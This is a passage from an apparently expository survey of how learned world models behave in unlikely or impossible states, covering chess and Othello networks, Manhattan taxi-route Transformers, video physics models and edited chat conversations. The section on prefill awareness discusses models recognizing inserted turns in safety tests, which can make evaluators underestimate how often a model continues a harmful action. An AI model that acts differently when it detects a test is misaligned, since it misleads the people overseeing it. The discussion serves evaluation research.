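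Pleiss and colleagues regard the rise in illegal moves as their best evidence that the models do not reliably apply the rules, because the rules are the same in every position. But the scattered boards also require players to get out of check, which the other boards rarely do. The player to move was in check on 54% of scattered boards, compared with 0.4% of the common openings. Positions in check accounted for between 57% and 97% of illegal moves on scattered boards, depending on the model. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made an illegal move on 21.9% of the boards in check but only about 1% of the others, so its remaining difficulty was almost entirely with check rather than with unfamiliar arrangements in general. The other models did get worse on scattered boards even without check. GPT-4o's illegal-move rate, for example, rose from 32.7% after random moves to 51.7% on scattered boards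 without check.

Move quality fell too. Without extended reasoning, the GPT models' legal moves on scattered boards were no better than random legal moves. GPT-5 improved greatly with moderate reasoning, but its legal moves on these boards still worsened its position by an average of 1.9 pawns by Stockfish's estimate, compared with less than a tenth of a pawn in common openings. All these figures describe models released between March 2023 and February 2026, and they depend greatly on how a model is run, as the effect of reasoning shows.

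An illegal move from a language model may also come from misreading the board. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six models to evaluate positions without pawns before and after rotating the board 180 degrees. The rotation moves White's pieces to Black's usual side but doesn't affect who is winning. At most 10.6% of the pairs received evaluations within three pawns of each other. The models declined to evaluate 1,367 rotated positions and usually called them illegal. In 818 of these answers, they said one side had more than one king, although each side always had exactly one.

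The same models declined between 44.2% and 96.0% of 500 illegal positions, such as boards with two White kings. Since they also declined so many legal boards, a refusal alone is weak evidence that a model detected an illegal position. The invented kings also make illegal moves on scattered boards harder to interpret, because a model can apply the rules correctly to a board it has misread.

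## Forced detours through legal but unlikely states

An experimenter can also put a network in a strange state without editing its activations, by replacing some of its moves with legal ones it would seldom choose. Each resulting state has a legal history, so it is off-policy, like the interrupted games in the Amidar study, rather than unreachable. Unlike the edits to the Othello board, forced moves also test whether the network can work out the state from the list of moves.

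### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained Transformers to give driving directions in Manhattan. The street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, but the training data did not include it. Each training sequence gave a start and a destination, listed the turns between them as compass directions such as "N" or "SW", and finished with an end-of-ride token.

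The researchers used three training sets: 2.9 million shortest routes based on real taxi rides, 31 million routes that were shortest under randomly simulated traffic, and 91 million random walks.

All three networks did very well by the usual measures. Given new pairs of start and destination, they produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time. Each network's most probable next turn was legal almost 100% of the time.

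A model can score well on the next turn without tracking the state at all. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. A model that picks a column at random makes an illegal move only if that column is full. On a grid with 1,000 rows, its choice is legal in more than 99% of states.

### Same state, same continuations

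Longer continuations are more informative. Suppose intersections A, B and C lie in a row from west to east. The street from A to B is one-way, and the street between B and C is two-way. A taxi at A or B can only go east, and a taxi at C can only go west.

A and B allow the same next turn, so a single prediction can't show whether a network distinguishes them. But "east, east" is legal only from A. A network that confused the two intersections would get the first turn right and the second wrong. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about machines with finitely many states, guarantees that for any two states of the smallest machine that describes a domain, some continuation is legal from only one of them. Vafa and colleagues test whether a network finds such continuations, and call this test *sequence distinction*.

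The other test, *sequence compression*, uses two histories that lead to the same state. A taxi that starts at A and goes east arrives at B, and so does a taxi that starts at C and goes west. The same continuations are legal for both. Shortest routes never double back, so a network trained only on them might accept "east" after the first history and reject it after the second.

In the taxi study, a state is the current intersection and the destination. A network accepts a continuation if it gives every turn a probability above 1%. To test compression, the researchers took two histories that lead to the same state, sampled 30 continuations from the network after one, and checked whether it also accepted them after the other. The pair failed if the network rejected any turn. The distinction test uses two histories that lead to different states. Recall is the share of continuations legal only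 after the first history that the network also accepts only after the first. Precision is the share of continuations the network accepts only after the first history that are legal only after the first on the real map.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Shortest, with simulated traffic | 100% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
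| Random walks | 100% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The network trained on random walks told different states apart almost perfectly, but half the time it treated the same state differently after different histories. That failure rate depends on the 1% threshold. In a smaller run with a threshold of 0.01%, its compression score was 79% and its distinction recall was still 97%. The networks trained on shortest routes did badly on distinction at every threshold the researchers tried, so the evidence against them is stronger.

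### Nonexistent streets and forced turns

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. They sampled 6,400 routes between random intersections and traced them on the real map. Whenever a route took an illegal turn, their program added a street, choosing the one that let the route continue legally for longest. The resulting maps contained streets labeled northwest that ran east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others. As a control, they put random errors into correct routes at the same rate. The map from those routes looked much more like Manhattan, so they concluded that the networks' errors were not just occasional slips.

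They then forced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn or with the legal turn it assigned the lowest probability. They always left a way to reach the destination within 100 turns. The table shows the percentage of routes that remained valid.

| Training routes and type of detour | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
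| Shortest, random detours | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest with traffic, random detours | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks, random detours | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |
| Shortest, least likely turns | 99 | 66 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest with traffic, least likely turns | 96 | 64 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks, least likely turns | 99 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 51 |

What a failure after a detour shows depends on the network's training data. A shortest route never doubles back, so a ride with a detour usually has probability zero in the shortest-route data, just as "abaa" does in the language of a's and b's. The street map still defines the legal turns after the detour, but the training data don't determine how the network should continue. In the random walks, every legal ride within the length limit has some chance of occurring, so the data determine which turns are legal, and a failure shows that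 the network learned them imperfectly.

### Othello and the choice of training data

Vafa and colleagues applied the same tests to the two Othello networks from Li and colleagues. The network trained on random games scored 98% on compression and at least 99% on both distinction precision and distinction recall. The network trained on championship games scored 0% on compression, 65% on distinction precision and 27% on distinction recall.

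The first network produced legal games at least 97% of the time, even when the researchers replaced half of its moves with random legal ones. For the championship network, the rate fell from 100% to 66% when they replaced 1% of moves, and to 5% when they replaced 10%. At the 1% rate, a 60-move game has about a 45% chance of containing a replaced move, so roughly three-quarters of the games with a replaced move also contained an illegal one.

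The results suggest that random data teach the rules better than expert data. Expert games contain neither illegal moves nor bad ones, so a network trained on them doesn't have to learn the difference. The amount of data could also explain the gap, since Li and colleagues had far fewer championship games than random ones. The taxi results are weak evidence against that explanation. The network trained with simulated traffic had ten times as many routes as the one trained on plain shortest routes, and about 17 times as many parameters, but it handled detours no better, so the variety of the routes seems to matter more than their number.

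The random-game network's success is also less impressive than it looks. Its training games consist of random legal moves, so forcing one leads to a position much like those it was trained on.

### A wrong turn with the right map

The nonexistent streets suggest that the network trained on random walks has an incoherent map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) reached a different conclusion in *World Modeling in Transformers*. From the same network's activations, they could identify the current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. Linear probes also predicted where each legal turn would lead, with 89.2% accuracy at intersections that were not in the probes' training data.

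To test whether the network uses this information, the researchers put a taxi one turn from its destination and changed the network's representation of the taxi's position to another intersection next to the destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the network chose the correct turn from the new position in more than half of the trials.

Beckmann and colleagues attribute the illegal turns to interference between the network's representations of different intersections. The network stores thousands of intersections as overlapping directions in its activations. When the signal for the current intersection weakens, the signals for others can dominate, and the network may choose a turn that is legal at a different intersection. This happens mostly when a ride is already long and the destination is still far away. States with at least 60 turns taken and at least 20 to go made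 up 0.1% of states in ordinary rides. In rides between random intersections, they made up 5.4% of states but accounted for 57% of the illegal turns. Repeated detours also push rides into such states.

Similarly, the failures on the compression test arose after the histories, during long continuations. In all 146 pairs of histories that the researchers inspected, including the 94 that failed the test, the network's activations encoded the correct shared intersection after both histories. When the researchers kept the histories fixed and moved the destination farther away, the compression score fell from 98% to 17%.

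Losing track of position probably explains only part of the failure. When the researchers strengthened the network's representation of the correct position after every turn, success on the detour test rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%, and compression from 52% to 69%. The edit may have repaired the tracking only partly, since it acted at a single layer, or the network may have other weaknesses.

The networks trained on shortest routes appear to lack a usable map. Vafa and colleagues' probe correctly identified the current intersection 91% of the time in the network trained on plain shortest routes. But when Beckmann and colleagues edited that network's representation of its position, it made the appropriate turn in only 27% of trials, compared with at least 82% for networks trained on random walks.

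Some of the weakness also came from short training. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained a narrower network for six passes over the random walks instead of one. With 75% random detours, 85% of its routes were valid, compared with 74% in the original study. When they also trained the network to predict its own next internal state, the figure rose to 95%. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training a network to predict several turns at once improved its compression and its resistance to 1% detours, even on shortest routes. The fragility that Vafa and colleagues found therefore depends on more than the type of data.

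### Searching for a legal game that causes an illegal move

Random detours may miss a network's weak points. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, instead searched for legal chess games that would make a model break the rules. Let W(s) be the set of legal moves after a history s, and let m(s) be the move the model chooses. The model is *sound* if

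m(s) ∈ W(s) for every legal history s after which a legal move exists.

No number of passed tests can prove that a model is sound, since a single counterexample would disprove it. Soundness also requires less than capturing all the rules. A taxi network that recognized only one legal turn at each intersection could be sound, even though it would miss the others.

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 models with 86 million parameters each, using six sets of games and four training objectives. The models read only lists of moves. In each test, the model played Black against a search program that made only legal moves. The program succeeded if the model made an illegal move or wrongly declared the game over. Each model played from 1,000 openings taken from its own training games.

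The program chose its moves in one of five ways. The table gives the success rates against two models trained with standard next-token prediction, one on 10 million random games and the other on 16 million human games from Lichess. The last column shows the results when the Lichess model started from openings of 60 random legal moves.

| How the program chose White's move | Random games | Lichess games | Lichess games, random openings |
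|---|---|---|---|
| Makes an illegal reply as probable as possible | 97% | 39% | 86% |
| At random | 67% | 11% | 50% |
| Makes a board probe as wrong as possible | 54% | 6% | 25% |
| Least likely move according to the model | 52% | 7% | 37% |
| Most likely move according to the model | 17% | 29% | 35% |

None of the 24 models was sound, yet those trained on the largest sets made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time in ordinary games. Forcing the least likely move, as Vafa and colleagues did in their harsher detours, was a weak attack here and worked no better than forcing a random move against either model, so surviving such detours is poor evidence that a model is sound.

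The amount of training data made a clear difference. Against models trained on 500,000 random games, the strongest search succeeded at least 99.6% of the time. But the type of data seems to have had the opposite effect from Othello, since the model trained on human games from Lichess looked much sounder than the one trained on random games. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that a model trained on good play tends to steer the game back to familiar positions. Random openings more than doubled the strongest search's success rate, which supports this explanation.

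Game length also complicates the comparison. Against random moves, games lasted 50 moves on average with the Lichess model and 107 with the other model, probably because a model trained on human play wins sooner. The Lichess model therefore had less time to make a mistake. Another complication is that many of the failures were false claims that the game had ended. For the model trained on random games, these claims made up about half of the strongest search's successes, and illegal moves occurred in 44.5% of games.

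Two of the training objectives trained the models to predict all the legal moves at each point instead of just the next move played. This usually delayed the first mistake. Against the strongest search, the model trained on 10 million random games lasted 81 moves on average instead of 52. But many of these models failed abruptly once a game passed 150 moves, the longest in their training data. The rules of chess don't change at that point, so the failure suggests that the models' predictions depended partly on how many moves had been played.

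### Whether the probed board drives the moves

Balogh and Jelasity also tested whether the board that a probe decodes from a model determines the model's moves. Choosing White's moves to confuse the probe made the decoded board much less accurate, but was often no better than random play at causing illegal moves. When this method caused an illegal move, the move was usually illegal on the decoded board too. For the Lichess model, only 19% of these moves would have been legal on that board. Errors in the decoded board therefore explain few of the illegal moves.

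Two of the four objectives trained the probe together with the model. These probes became almost perfectly accurate on the larger datasets, but the models were hardly any sounder. The activation changes that would improve the probe's reading were also nearly perpendicular to those that would improve the predicted move. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the probed boards play no causal role in most of the models.

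That conclusion is too broad for the evidence. Their probes read only the last layer, where a network has little computation left before it outputs a move. Editing the board starting in the middle layers did change the Othello model's predictions, and Karvonen's edits to Chess-GPT's board also changed its moves. The new results show that an accurate probe may read information that the output doesn't depend on at that layer, but they don't rule out that the models used a board earlier in the computation. Testing that would require editing the board in those earlier layers.

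### Unlikely and unreachable states compared

Forced detours are easy to run because they require only the rules of the domain and the model's predictions, with no probes or edits. Even the strongest chess search took about 29 seconds per game on one processor against the model trained on random games, compared with 1.5 seconds for always playing the least likely move. Testing an unreachable state is equally easy if the model accepts a complete board as input. If it accepts only moves, the experimenter has to train a probe, edit the activations and then check that the edit worked through the network's ordinary computation.

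Unlikely states are also easier to verify than impossible ones. The list of moves proves that an unlikely state is reachable, and every rule applies to it. Proving that a state is unreachable can be very hard. *Complexity of Retrograde and Helpmate Chess Problems* (2020) proves that deciding whether a chess position can arise in a legal game is PSPACE-complete when the board can be of any size. The problem is therefore as hard as any that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and no fast general method is known. Experimenters avoid it by choosing positions that are easy to prove unreachable, such as one that would need more promotions than there are pawns.

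The correct answer in an unreachable state may be uncertain if the description of the state contradicts itself. In a 2024 GitHub discussion, *I'm experiencing Stockfish 16.1 failing to respond*, a user had given the chess engine a position in which Black had the right to castle but no rooks, and Stockfish crashed. An experimenter who uses an engine to score such positions first has to check that the rules define an answer.

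Because a detour leads to a legal state, a failure after one shows that the model doesn't follow the rules reliably in legal situations, but it doesn't identify the cause. The taxi network, for example, had an accurate map and still took illegal turns because it lost track of its location. A failure on an edited board is ambiguous in a different way, since the edit itself may have been faulty. If the edit was sound, the failure suggests a problem in how the model derives moves from the board.

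Unreachable states can expose shortcuts that no detour can. In the checkerboard variant of Othello, for example, a network could ignore disc colors without making a mistake in any legal game, but recoloring one disc can reveal the shortcut. Such a network would be perfectly sound by Balogh and Jelasity's definition, even though it hadn't learned the rule about enclosing an opponent's disc.

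## Recognizing that a state is impossible

A model may continue correctly from an impossible state without indicating that the state is impossible. Recognizing this requires knowledge of which states are reachable as well as the transition rule, as with the unreachable corner of the grid.

A model can recognize that a state is impossible without being able to find the right moves in it, and vice versa. An Othello board with three discs is unreachable, because every game starts with four and discs never leave the board. An observer could recognize that this board is impossible by counting the discs, without knowing how captures work. The complete list of Othello patterns would produce the right moves on this board but would not identify it as impossible.

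Recognition is easier when the model's input includes the history. Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen, and the screen then drops to reveal an empty floor. An empty floor is an ordinary state, and it is impossible here only because the ball rolled behind the screen. A model that remembers the ball can use a transition rule to predict what should be there, and detect the problem by comparing the prediction with what appears. Video tests check for this ability, not for knowledge of every reachable state.

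### Measuring surprise

The usual test, *violation of expectation*, comes from research on infants. Psychologists show an infant two similar scenes, one of which contains a physically impossible event. If infants look longer at the impossible scene, the psychologists infer that it violated an expectation. Infants may also look longer at a scene because they prefer its appearance, so experimenters usually let them get used to the display first.

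Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, applied the method to V-JEPA, a network from Meta. Its encoder turns video into activations, and its predictor fills in the activations for parts of the video that the researchers hide. During a test, the network receives a few frames and predicts the activations for the frames that follow. Its "surprise" at time t is the prediction error

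Sₜ = ‖p(f(context)) − g(future)‖₁,

where f encodes the frames seen so far, p predicts from them, g encodes the frames that actually follow, and the bars stand for the total absolute difference. The researchers average Sₜ over the clip or take its maximum.

Prediction error also depends on how busy a scene is, so the researchers compare matched clips that differ only in the impossible event. In clips about hidden objects, average surprise was around 0.56 to 0.57 and varied from clip to clip by about 0.012 to 0.016. The impossible version raised the average by only 0.008, so a busy but possible clip could easily score higher than a calm, impossible one.

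V-JEPA gave the impossible clip the higher score in 98% of pairs on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab, where chance is 50%. On a private IntPhys test set, it did at least as well as people on every property. A smaller version did much better than untrained networks on object permanence (hidden objects continue to exist), but not significantly better on GRASP's tests of collisions or solidity (objects can't pass through each other). The benchmark accuracies are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the number of context frames that gave the best result for each property.

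### A harder benchmark

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder set of 1,416 clips, with realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay out of sight for longer. The table shows accuracy on both benchmarks. For the main set, the researchers reported each model's best result over about a dozen settings.

| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
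|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| People (majority of three) | not tested here | 96.4% | 92.4% |

The people judged each clip separately, which is harder than picking the impossible clip from a pair. The predictive models scored near chance in both formats. Bordes and colleagues suggest that the longer gaps require more memory than the models have. These results only cover models from 2025 and earlier, but they show that models can score nearly perfectly on simple scenes and still perform near chance on realistic ones.

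### Whether image statistics could produce the surprise

Garrido and colleagues tested for simple visual cues by running 20 untrained networks on the same clips. These networks scored close to 50% on IntPhys. On GRASP's clips about objects that need support, they averaged 58.4%, so the possible and impossible clips must differ in ways a network can detect without learning any physics. V-JEPA scored 98.1% on those clips, so such cues explain only a small part of its success. But a trained network can also respond to properties that an untrained one misses, such as unusual motion.

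IntPhys and IntPhys 2 group clips in fours, made up of two pairs. In one example, a silver ball rolls down a path. In the first pair, a brick obstacle is in the way, so the ball can change course but can't pass straight through. In the second pair, there is no obstacle, so rolling straight on is possible and changing course is not. A model whose error depends only on the ball's path will get one pair right and the other wrong, scoring 50%, so a preference for one kind of path can't explain V-JEPA's 98% on IntPhys.

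V-JEPA 2 failed in this way in a recent test. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) rendered a ball falling toward either a solid platform or an opening. The ball then either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. It should stop at the platform and fall through the opening. Across 256 versions of the scene, the network's average error was higher when the ball stopped than when it kept falling, whether it met the platform or the opening. So the impossible outcome had the higher error at the opening but the lower error at the platform.

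The researchers also tried to flag impossible clips with a single error threshold, set on separate scenes. Accuracy was 80.7% over the opening and 27.1% on the platform. The threshold flagged about 69% of lawful clips, including every clip in which the ball came to rest on the platform.

This experiment used one family of simple scenes, and the version of the network may have affected the result. Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested three sizes of V-JEPA 2 on IntPhys in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*. The middle one scored 84.2% and the largest 54.2%. Hristov and colleagues appear to have used the largest. Their result is still a clear counterexample to treating prediction error as a general measure of physical surprise.

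Other controls support the same conclusion. When Hristov and colleagues replaced real clips with a single repeated frame, a smaller V-JEPA 2's error rose on average, although nothing moves impossibly in a still picture. Shifting the colors throughout a clip lowered the error. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that a different video model had higher surprise when objects teleported, and compares this with the effect of a sudden color change. Hristov and colleagues found that color changes also raised that model's error. However, real objects rarely change color either, so a sudden color change is not a purely visual control.

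### Whether the surprise is in the right place

If a model's error rises because a ball has vanished, it should rise where the ball ought to be. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked where and when each violation occurred and measured the error there as well as over the whole picture. For one small V-JEPA model early in training, the two measures led to different verdicts on 43 of 150 pairs (28.7%).

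That figure is hard to interpret because the model was right on only 44% of pairs by the whole-picture measure and 47% by the local one, and two nearly random scores will often disagree. The results on clips about continuous motion are more informative. A model trained on video from cameras worn by young children scored about 80% over the whole picture but 54% in the marked regions, so most of its apparent success came from outside those regions. A larger model trained on more varied video scored about 68% over the whole picture and 73% in the marked regions.

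Xie and Alanwar rendered a moving ball and hid its path from V-JEPA 2. They then compared the network's prediction for the hidden region with the activations for two versions of the scene, one with the ball still there and one without it. At the first step, the middle-sized network's prediction was closer to the version with the ball in 92% of scenes, but about 0.3 seconds later this fell to 0%. The prediction still contained some trace of the ball, but too little to make it closer to that version. When the researchers also hid most of the surrounding picture, as in the network's training, the prediction stayed closer to the version with the ball for 1.1 seconds, so the result depends on how much of the scene the network is shown.

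The same network scored 84.2% on IntPhys. Brief extra training on scenes with balls in boxes raised that score to 93.3%, and the network began to predict that a ball would still be in its box. But extra training without boxes also raised the IntPhys score, so for these networks a better score was not evidence of a better memory for hidden objects. On films in which an object impossibly leaves a closed hand, V-JEPA 2's error followed the amount of motion rather than the moments that people rated as surprising.

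### Recognition without correct continuation

A network can contain information about plausibility that its output doesn't reflect. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) studied video generators, which create a clip by removing noise in many small steps. They ran the generators backward from finished IntPhys and InfLevel clips and trained linear probes on the resulting activations. For the best generator, the probes classified single clips as possible or impossible with 81.3% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for probes on V-JEPA 2. The same kind of probe scored 50% on the compressed video that the generators take as input, so the distinction emerges inside the generators.

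Such generators still produce videos that break physical laws. They resemble the tic-tac-toe models discussed earlier, whose activations separated legal boards from impossible ones although their moves didn't reflect the difference. In both cases, the probes' accuracy doesn't show that the network uses the information. The signal may also be weaker in realistic scenes. On IntPhys 2, Hristov and colleagues' probes reached only 57.9% accuracy for V-JEPA 2, while probes on simple color and motion statistics scored 50%.

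### Conversations with a replaced turn

A language model's conversation is also a state, and experimenters can edit it, often by *prefilling*, which means writing text into one of the model's turns. A language model gives almost any text a small probability, so the edited conversation is usually off-policy rather than strictly unreachable. The rules of language don't reveal the edit, so to recognize it, a model has to know something about how it would have written the turn or notice that the turn doesn't fit the rest of the conversation.

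Wang, Mahajan and colleagues tested this with 14 models in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). They made 14 versions of each of 198 conversations from two public collections, for a total of 2,772 items. Two versions of each conversation kept the original text, and the other twelve replaced one of the assistant's turns with a turn from another source. Each model then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely the turn was to have come from a different source than the assistant's other turns.

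The researchers measured how often a replaced turn received a higher rating than an original one, where chance would give 0.5. They left out the 198 items whose replacement was obviously off-topic.

| Model | Detection score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.34 |

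The tested models had not written the original turns either, so the scores measure how well they detect a mismatch between turns, not how well they recognize their own writing. The best models were often right, but a score of 0.80 means that a replaced turn looked less suspicious than a randomly chosen original one time in five.

When the researchers asked the models only to continue the conversation, every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its answers. In one conversation about a Holocaust denier, the inserted turn was about a piece of software. Claude Sonnet 4 rated it 100 when asked, but continued the conversation as if the turn weren't there. In another, the inserted turn was a formal list in the middle of a casual chat about local crime. The same model rated this turn 85, but copied its formal style when continuing the conversation.

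The result therefore depends heavily on how the model is asked. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), which also studies whether models recognize their own text, the instructions tell the model that there is a 50% chance that researchers wrote the start of its answer, and they list signs to look for. A model that detects the inserted text with these instructions might not detect it in an ordinary conversation.

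### How recognition changes what a test measures

An edit can affect a model even if the model doesn't mention it. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues used harmless questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters, and kept those it answered the same way in seven wordings. They then inserted text that argued for the opposite choice, and recorded whether the model returned to its usual answer and whether it said, when asked afterwards, that someone else had written the text.

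The table shows approximate results for Claude Opus 4.5 when the inserted text took the form of its own reasoning.

| | Returned to its usual answer | Followed the inserted text |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged the text as inserted | 24% | 11% |
| Did not flag it | 25% | 40% |

The model never flagged text that it had written itself. But it raised no flag in about half of the cases where it returned to its usual answer, and it did not return in about a third of the cases where it raised a flag. A change in behavior is therefore poor evidence of recognition. The model may have returned because it favored its usual answer. In support of this explanation, all eight models in this experiment were far more likely to depart from inserted text that opposed their usual answer than from inserted text that supported it, although both kinds were equally artificial.

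Whether a model recognizes an impossible state matters more in safety tests. In one common design, evaluators insert turns in which the model appears to have begun doing something harmful, and check whether it continues, to learn what it would do if it really had begun. When Wang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 about such turns after it had continued, it denied writing 88% of them.

Suppose a model recognizes a share r of the edited conversations. If it carries on with the harmful action at rate a when it recognizes the edit and at rate b when it doesn't, the evaluators will observe

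r × a + (1 − r) × b.

If r is 88%, a is zero and b is 50%, the measured rate is 6%. The evaluators might conclude that the model nearly always stops, although it carries on half the time when it takes the earlier turns for its own. The test could also overestimate how often a model carries on, if the model treats an obviously artificial conversation as fiction and plays along.

The 88% can't simply be put into this formula. There were no comparable harmful conversations that the model had really written, so nobody knows how often it would have denied writing those too. The question also came after the continuation, and the model might not have considered who wrote the turns until it was asked.

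The same problem can arise even when no one asks about authorship. When Chess-GPT imitated weak players after random openings, its moves reflected both the position and how it seemed to have come about. The Othello network was less able to respond this way because it could only output moves and had trained on random games.

Evaluators can reduce the problem by removing signs of the edit. In one set of transcripts, the testing software had added hidden tags to some messages, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a reason for denying that it had written those messages. Giving the editing model examples of the tested model's writing also reduced detection. But a low detection rate under one prompt doesn't prove that a model can't recognize the edit. When asked more explicitly, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the cases in which researchers had altered its reasoning, up from about 35%.

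## What these tests predict about deployment

Developers need to know how a model will behave in situations that arise once people use it. Few need it to handle a chess position in which one side has fifteen knights, so a test on such an impossible state is useful to them if it helps forecast the model's behavior in use. Witty and colleagues proposed their tests for this purpose. A deployed agent will meet states it never saw in training, and they reasoned that evaluators can learn how it will behave there by placing it in states it could not have seen.

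The forecast depends on three premises:

1. The model responds correctly in unreachable states.
2. The best explanation is that it applies a rule of the domain.
3. The same rule will govern its behavior in new deployment states.

### How a state becomes reachable after training

Whether a state is reachable depends on the starting states and the available actions. If deployment adds to either, every state that was reachable in training stays reachable, and others may become reachable. A software fault or another person's intervention works like an extra action, so either can produce a state that was unreachable in training.

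Suppose a software agent is instructed to pay every invoice exactly once, and a receipt proves payment. Each invoice starts in an "open" folder with no receipt. The agent's only action sends the money, writes a receipt file and moves the invoice to a "paid" folder, all in one step.

In deployment, the program crashes after writing a receipt but before moving the invoice. When the agent restarts, it finds a receipt for an open invoice, a state that its own action could never have produced. A colleague who paid the bill by hand could also produce it. The table compares two rules the agent might have learned.

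| Folder | Receipt | Reachable in training | "Pay if there is no receipt" | "Pay if the invoice is open" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | No | Yes | Pay | Pay |
| Open | Yes | No | Don't pay | Pay |
| Paid | No | No | Pay | Don't pay |
| Paid | Yes | Yes | Don't pay | Don't pay |

The rules give the same result on every invoice in training, so a perfect training record can't show which one the agent follows. After the crash, an agent following the rule about folders pays the bill twice. An experimenter could find out which rule the agent follows before release by copying a receipt into place and watching what the agent does.

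A paid-folder invoice with no receipt is a harder case. Under the training setup it must be unpaid, because only a payment creates a receipt and nothing deletes one. But if people can delete receipts in deployment, the missing receipt doesn't show that the invoice is unpaid, and the agent should probably ask someone. The change that makes a state reachable can therefore also change the correct response. A test scored by the training rules would penalize an agent that asks. Some faults also leave no trace. If the program crashes after sending the money but before writing the receipt, the invoice looks ordinary.

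Witty and colleagues count a state as reachable only if its probability exceeds a small threshold, so some states they count as unreachable can still occur in a large deployment. A crash with a one-in-a-million chance per payment would probably not occur in 10,000 training payments, but ten million payments in deployment would produce about ten crashes.

No plausible fault would put fifteen white knights on a chessboard, so that test can support a forecast only indirectly, by revealing something about the rule the model uses. The receipt test also checks a state that may occur in deployment. Witty and colleagues recommend choosing edits that match the variation evaluators expect in deployment.

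### How far a good score reaches

If a model makes no errors on 1,000 randomly drawn test states, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its error rate on such states is below about 0.3%. But states in deployment come from a different distribution, so the bound doesn't apply to them.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety research, points out that a planner searching through a model's predictions can favor actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. In one set of experiments described below, the planner evaluates 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds, or 9,000 in total. If the model were far too optimistic about one sequence in a thousand, the planner would evaluate about nine such sequences and shift its search toward them.

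The forecast doesn't have to rely on sampling, because a few well-chosen states can reveal which rule a model applies, and that rule also covers untested states. This is a good argument, but it depends almost entirely on the claim that the model applies a rule. It also assumes that the correct responses came from the model's ordinary computation, not from a side effect of the edit or from detecting an artificial state.

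### Why a list of local rules may be enough

The main objection to that claim is that local rules can give the same answers as a general one, as the complete list of Othello patterns does. This objection matters a great deal for deciding what a model has learned, but less for forecasting its behavior. If the local rules cover every input the model receives in deployment, we can expect it to behave as correctly as it would with a general rule.

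Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, make this idea precise for models that predict how actions change an environment. They split the next state into separate factors, such as the position of a block, and suppose that each factor k depends on only a few inputs. Let εₖ be the model's largest error in predicting factor k on the inputs that occurred in training. If each factor's inputs in a new state also occurred in training, then

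total error ≤ √(Σₖ εₖ²),

even if the state as a whole is new. With ten factors and an error of at most 0.01 on each, the total error is at most about 0.03. The Othello board with the recolored disc on E4 has the same structure, since the board was impossible but every pattern that made a move legal was familiar.

Nam and colleagues present this as one sufficient condition, and it assumes that the model has already learned the right local mechanisms in training. That assumption can fail for the invoice agent. The correct rule depends only on whether a receipt exists, and training includes invoices with and without one. But the folder predicts the right action equally well in training, so the agent may have learned to rely on the folder instead.

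### What expert data leave undetermined

Learning from experts creates the same ambiguity on a larger scale. Let T(z, a) be the true next state after action a in state z, and suppose that the expert always chooses the action π(z). Consider a model that ignores the action it receives and always predicts

T̂(z, a) = T(z, π(z)).

This model makes no errors on the expert's data, because the action a in that data is always π(z). But it predicts only what happens when the expert is in control. If the expert is a driver who always brakes at red lights, the model can predict that the car stops at every red light, even when a planner asks what happens if the driver presses the accelerator. Nam and colleagues conclude that accuracy on expert data cannot distinguish a model of the environment from a predictor of expert behavior.

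An evaluator can distinguish them by keeping the state fixed and changing the action. If braking and accelerating lead to different next states, a model that predicts the same next state for both must be wrong about at least one.

Nam and colleagues trained several models on Push-T, where an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target, and tested them on new goals in the same environment. In Avoid-T, the agent must reach a corner without touching the block. In Stack-T, it must place the block over the target facing the opposite way. Each position and action stayed within its training range, and only the combinations were unusual. The resulting states were unfamiliar but reachable, so this test is milder than one on impossible states.

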